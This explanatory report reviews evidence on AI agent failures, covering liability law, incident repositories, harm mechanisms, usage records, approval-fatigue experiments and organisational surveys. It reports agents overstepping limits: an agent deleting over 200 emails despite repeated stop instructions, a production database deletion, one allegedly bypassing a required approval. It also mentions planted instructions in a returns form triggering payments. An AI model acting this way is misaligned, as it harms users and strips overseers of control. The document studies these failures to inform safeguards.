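The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants still have to prove that a defect caused their damage. The directive also treats the destruction or corruption of data as damage, but only if the data isn't used for professional purposes. A family whose photographs an agent erased could therefore have a claim, but the shop couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its order table,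 and neither could a business like PocketOS that lost its customers' bookings. Contracts and backups remain the main protection for these businesses.

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. For example, if a planted instruction made the refund agent email out a customer's address, the shop could blame the attacker, but it would probably have to explain why the agent was able to send the address.

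## Incident collections, usage records and surveys

Each case report or court decision describes a single failure. A collection of incidents shows which kinds of failure recur in public reports, but not how often agents fail, because it doesn't count the tasks that went well. Usage records from the companies that supply agents cover some of those tasks. Surveys can uncover incidents that organisations never made public, but only those the organisations noticed.

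### 695 incidents from two repositories

The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository catalogue press reports of harm and controversy involving AI. Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University narrowed the 3,754 records in the two collections to 695 incidents in which an agent failed someone using or encountering it (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026).

The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". This returned 979 records. They removed 29 duplicates and, after checking the original reports, another 255 records, mostly because no agent was involved. They also screened 280 of the records the search had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant incidents.

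The researchers use "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots, Amazon's Alexa speakers and Tesla's Autopilot. They class 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each thing the system produced. In the other 242, the high-autonomy group, the system took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. Only the systems in this second group resemble the refund agent.

Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes. An incident can have several modes, so the counts below add up to more than 695. The last column compares the modes with the seven categories.

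| Failure mode | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Nearest of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 170 | 91 | Wrong action |
| Unclear provenance: users can't tell where information came from | 224 | 184 | 40 | False claim |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 | None |
| Unclear agent role: users don't know it is an AI, or whom it speaks for | 88 | 63 | 25 | False claim |
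| Insufficient control: users can't easily pause or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 | None |
| No timely intervention: users see the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 | None |
| Behavioural drift over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 | Wrong action, loosely |
| Unhealthy dependency on the agent | 54 | 49 | 5 | None |
| Overextended authority: old permissions carry over to new purposes | 44 | 16 | 28 | Wrong action or improper disclosure |
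| Failed intervention or handoff to a person | 42 | 25 | 17 | None |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 | Destructive change, loosely |
| Limited visibility: users can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 | None |

Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the modes and was 0.95 for autonomy, far higher than the 0.014 between the two models that scored medical omissions for Gringras. But both coders had helped write the definitions, over more than sixteen rounds of revision, so outsiders might agree less.

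Most of the modes with no counterpart among the seven categories describe a control that was missing or didn't work, so the two lists complement each other. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, was a destructive change, which is what a developer needs to prevent. Wang and colleagues use the same incident to illustrate "no timely intervention", which explains why nobody stopped it.

The 12 modes do not correspond well to several of the seven categories. None of them covers an agent that fails to act. Failed intervention includes a case of harmful repetition, in which an Australian telecoms company's software kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Boundary violation includes a case of discrimination, in which Playground AI lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she asked it to make her photograph look more professional. Counting repetition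 or discrimination would require going through the 695 incidents again.

### How autonomy changes a failure

All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy, an unnoticed error is usually in a document that someone can still check. Deloitte, for instance, gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report with invented references, which an academic spotted after publication. At high autonomy, the error may already be in use. Lovable's coding agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

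Stopping the agent also becomes harder. An alignment director at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent start deleting her email and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer and shut down the program. Shutting it down worked because that was an enforced control rather than another instruction to the agent. The refund agent's operator needs a similar shutdown control that staff can use from anywhere.

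The finding that every mode occurs at both levels depends partly on the method, as the researchers acknowledge. They derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents, and a list based mainly on autonomous agents might look different. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products rather than autonomy. But people had no time to intervene in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others, a difference too large to dismiss easily.

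Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how an operator sets up an agent as well as on the model. This is plausible, but the incidents they studied involve different systems doing different tasks. Testing it would require running one model on one task under several setups, which they recommend.

### What never reaches a repository

Boundary violations make up 38% of the 695 incidents, but their share of all agent failures may be different because some failures are more likely to be reported than others. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31, which gave him a story to publish and a card charge as evidence. A customer who receives a $40 refund twice has a reason to keep quiet, and the shop may never notice. If an agent fails to pass on a safety warning, there is nothing to report until somebody gets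 hurt. The small number of published omissions and duplicate actions is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

Collections also repeat disputed claims from the reports they rely on. Wang and colleagues say Kiro bypassed a required second approval at Amazon, but Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame.

Neither repository records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it had taken since a person was last involved, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. The shop should include these five items on its own incident form, because they determine which control it needs next.

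Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software for monitoring agents, so researchers should treat these cases as leads. Before using them, a researcher would need to trace each one to an original report, remove duplicates and confirm that an agent was responsible. When Wang and colleagues checked their own 950 candidates in this way, 27% failed.

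### Sorting harm by intent

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents by how the harm came about. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, then checked them against a random sample of 200. The cases cover all kinds of AI, but the mechanisms also fit the refund agent.

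| Mechanism | Was harm intended? | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes, by the developer | The shop builds the agent to reject valid claims |
| Misuse | Yes, by the user | A customer uses the agent to get refunds for goods that arrived intact |
| Attack | Yes, by an attacker | Text planted in a returns form triggers a payment |
| AI failure | No | The agent refunds the armchair instead of the kettle |
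| Failure of human oversight | No | A clerk approves a $900 refund without reading the request |
| Integration harm | No | The agent works well, so the shop closes its phone line, and customers who don't use email can't claim |

Integration harm is a useful addition to the seven categories because the agent in that example has done nothing wrong, so someone who examined only its actions would miss the excluded customers. The scheme is less useful for choosing a technical control, because a wrong refund, an invented policy and a wiped order table could all be AI failures but need different safeguards.

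Hoffmann's cases also show how long a quiet failure can last. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received through a Medicaid programme. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of recipients. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. A shop could overlook wrongly refused refunds in the same way, and customers owed $40 would have less reason to sue.

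### What agents do in ordinary use

A developer's records include the uneventful work that incident collections omit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API, mostly in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Claude identified some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones.

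The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring about the average tool call, but it is weak evidence about the refund agent, because nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually undo an edit. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. When the refund agent looks up an order, refunds the buyer for a cracked kettle and emails them, one of its three calls is irreversible by that standard. Even in Anthropic's sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions, and the company couldn't tell which calls were real and which were tests.

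*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools published for the Model Context Protocol. Most tools that let an agent act, rather than only read, served medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems. Finance was the exception, with an unusually large number of such tools for high-stakes jobs. But a field's share of published tools can differ from its share of use. Finance and business management accounted for 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads.

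Anthropic has fuller records for its own coding agent, Claude Code, because it can follow a whole session. New users let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. Watching and intervening can work when an agent spends half an hour editing files that are not yet in use, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

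### Approval fatigue

People who receive many harmless requests tend to start approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Careful reading takes time and almost never turns up a problem, so skipping it seems safe until a dangerous request arrives.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them.

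Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through, the software showed each tester one clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

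Fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why the rate started so low. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. They may also not have understood the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 31 involved approval requests that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. In 80 reports, some of them among those 31, users had turned approval off, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

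People did better in a smaller independent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but participants who had to approve each action still accepted 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task, or 40%. In the initial sample, participants who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case, although only 16 participants were in the group that wrote rules.

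These results undermine the earlier assumption that a clerk will catch 80% of a database agent's serious errors and so cut the expected loss from $50 per action to $10. A clerk who catches 13.6% would cut it only to $43.20, and one who catches 5% to $47.50.

Adding a second reviewer may not help if both defer to the software. Hoffmann describes a voice-recognition system that the testing organisation ETS used to detect cheating in an English test for immigrants to the UK. The system flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, an obvious sign that something was wrong. ETS required two staff members to agree before it declared a result invalid, but they agreed to invalidate more than half of the flagged tests, and the government began deporting people based on those results.

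Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Of the 116 it let through, the testers refused only six, so a tired reviewer would have caught few of the commands the classifier missed. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the results for this experiment don't show how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

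That advice works only if such requests are rare and clear. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. This may be because plans contain more to disagree with, but they also describe what will happen in terms a person can assess. For the kettle recall, a clerk could approve one list of 300 refunds, with unusual amounts at the top, instead of 300 separate payments. Each request should also show whether the shop can reverse the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends. Its study of software practitioners found that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so the shop shouldn't assume that a clerk who approves requests faster over time has good reason to trust the agent.

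The shop can measure the problem by occasionally inserting a fake request that a careful clerk would reject, such as a refund for an order that never existed. If clerks approve most of these, the shop needs to send them fewer requests or set a limit that doesn't depend on their approval.

### What organisations report

Surveys of people who build agents suggest that most agents have worked only briefly without human intervention. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran for fewer than five. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) says the survey covered 306 practitioners, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the step figures as covering 86 deployed systems. Agents can still cause harm in so few steps. The refund agent needs three calls to refund a kettle, so it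 could finish three refunds within nine steps.

Official statistics rarely separate agents from other AI. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) collected its data between August and December 2025. A summary, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of those had cyber security measures for AI risks. Some of these businesses were only considering AI and had nothing yet to protect, so the share among businesses using AI may be higher.

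Companies that sell security products ask about agents more directly, but their results vary widely. The Paypers reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance. *Most firms hit by AI security incidents, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026) covers one by AvePoint, and AAP covers one by Economist Enterprise.

| Survey | Sponsor or publisher | Respondents | What it counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
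| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Security incidents related to agents, past year | Nearly two-thirds |
| AvePoint | AvePoint | 750 business leaders | "AI-related" security incidents, past year | 88.4% |
| Economist Enterprise | Rubrik | More than 800 decision-makers, all with agents in live use | A "disruptive agent-related incident", ever | 98% |

The surveys differ in wording and sample, so it is impossible to tell which figure is closest to the truth. An "AI-related" incident could be an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot. A "disruptive" one could be a wiped database or an agent that stopped working for an afternoon. All three sponsors also benefit if readers think incidents are common.

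Respondents can report too little as well as too much. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of organisations had found agents they didn't know they had, and an organisation can't report what an agent has done if it doesn't know the agent exists. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research Report*, based on 3,500 telephone interviews with businesses in 2025, warns that asking the person in charge of technology misses AI that employees use without permission. NCC Group, a security company, notes that the breaches survey similarly counts only incidents that organisations could identify and were willing to report.

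Confidence is especially poor evidence that a control exists. SecurityBrief UK describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than the agents needed, but only 33% said they enforced least privilege. A manager at the online shop might sincerely give both answers without ever checking what the agent's database login allows.

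More specific survey questions would produce better data. A survey could ask how many duplicate payments the organisation found last month, how many agent decisions it checked, and when it last restored a backup, rather than whether an agent has caused an incident. Researchers could then distinguish an organisation that reported no duplicates because it had never looked from one that had compared every payment.
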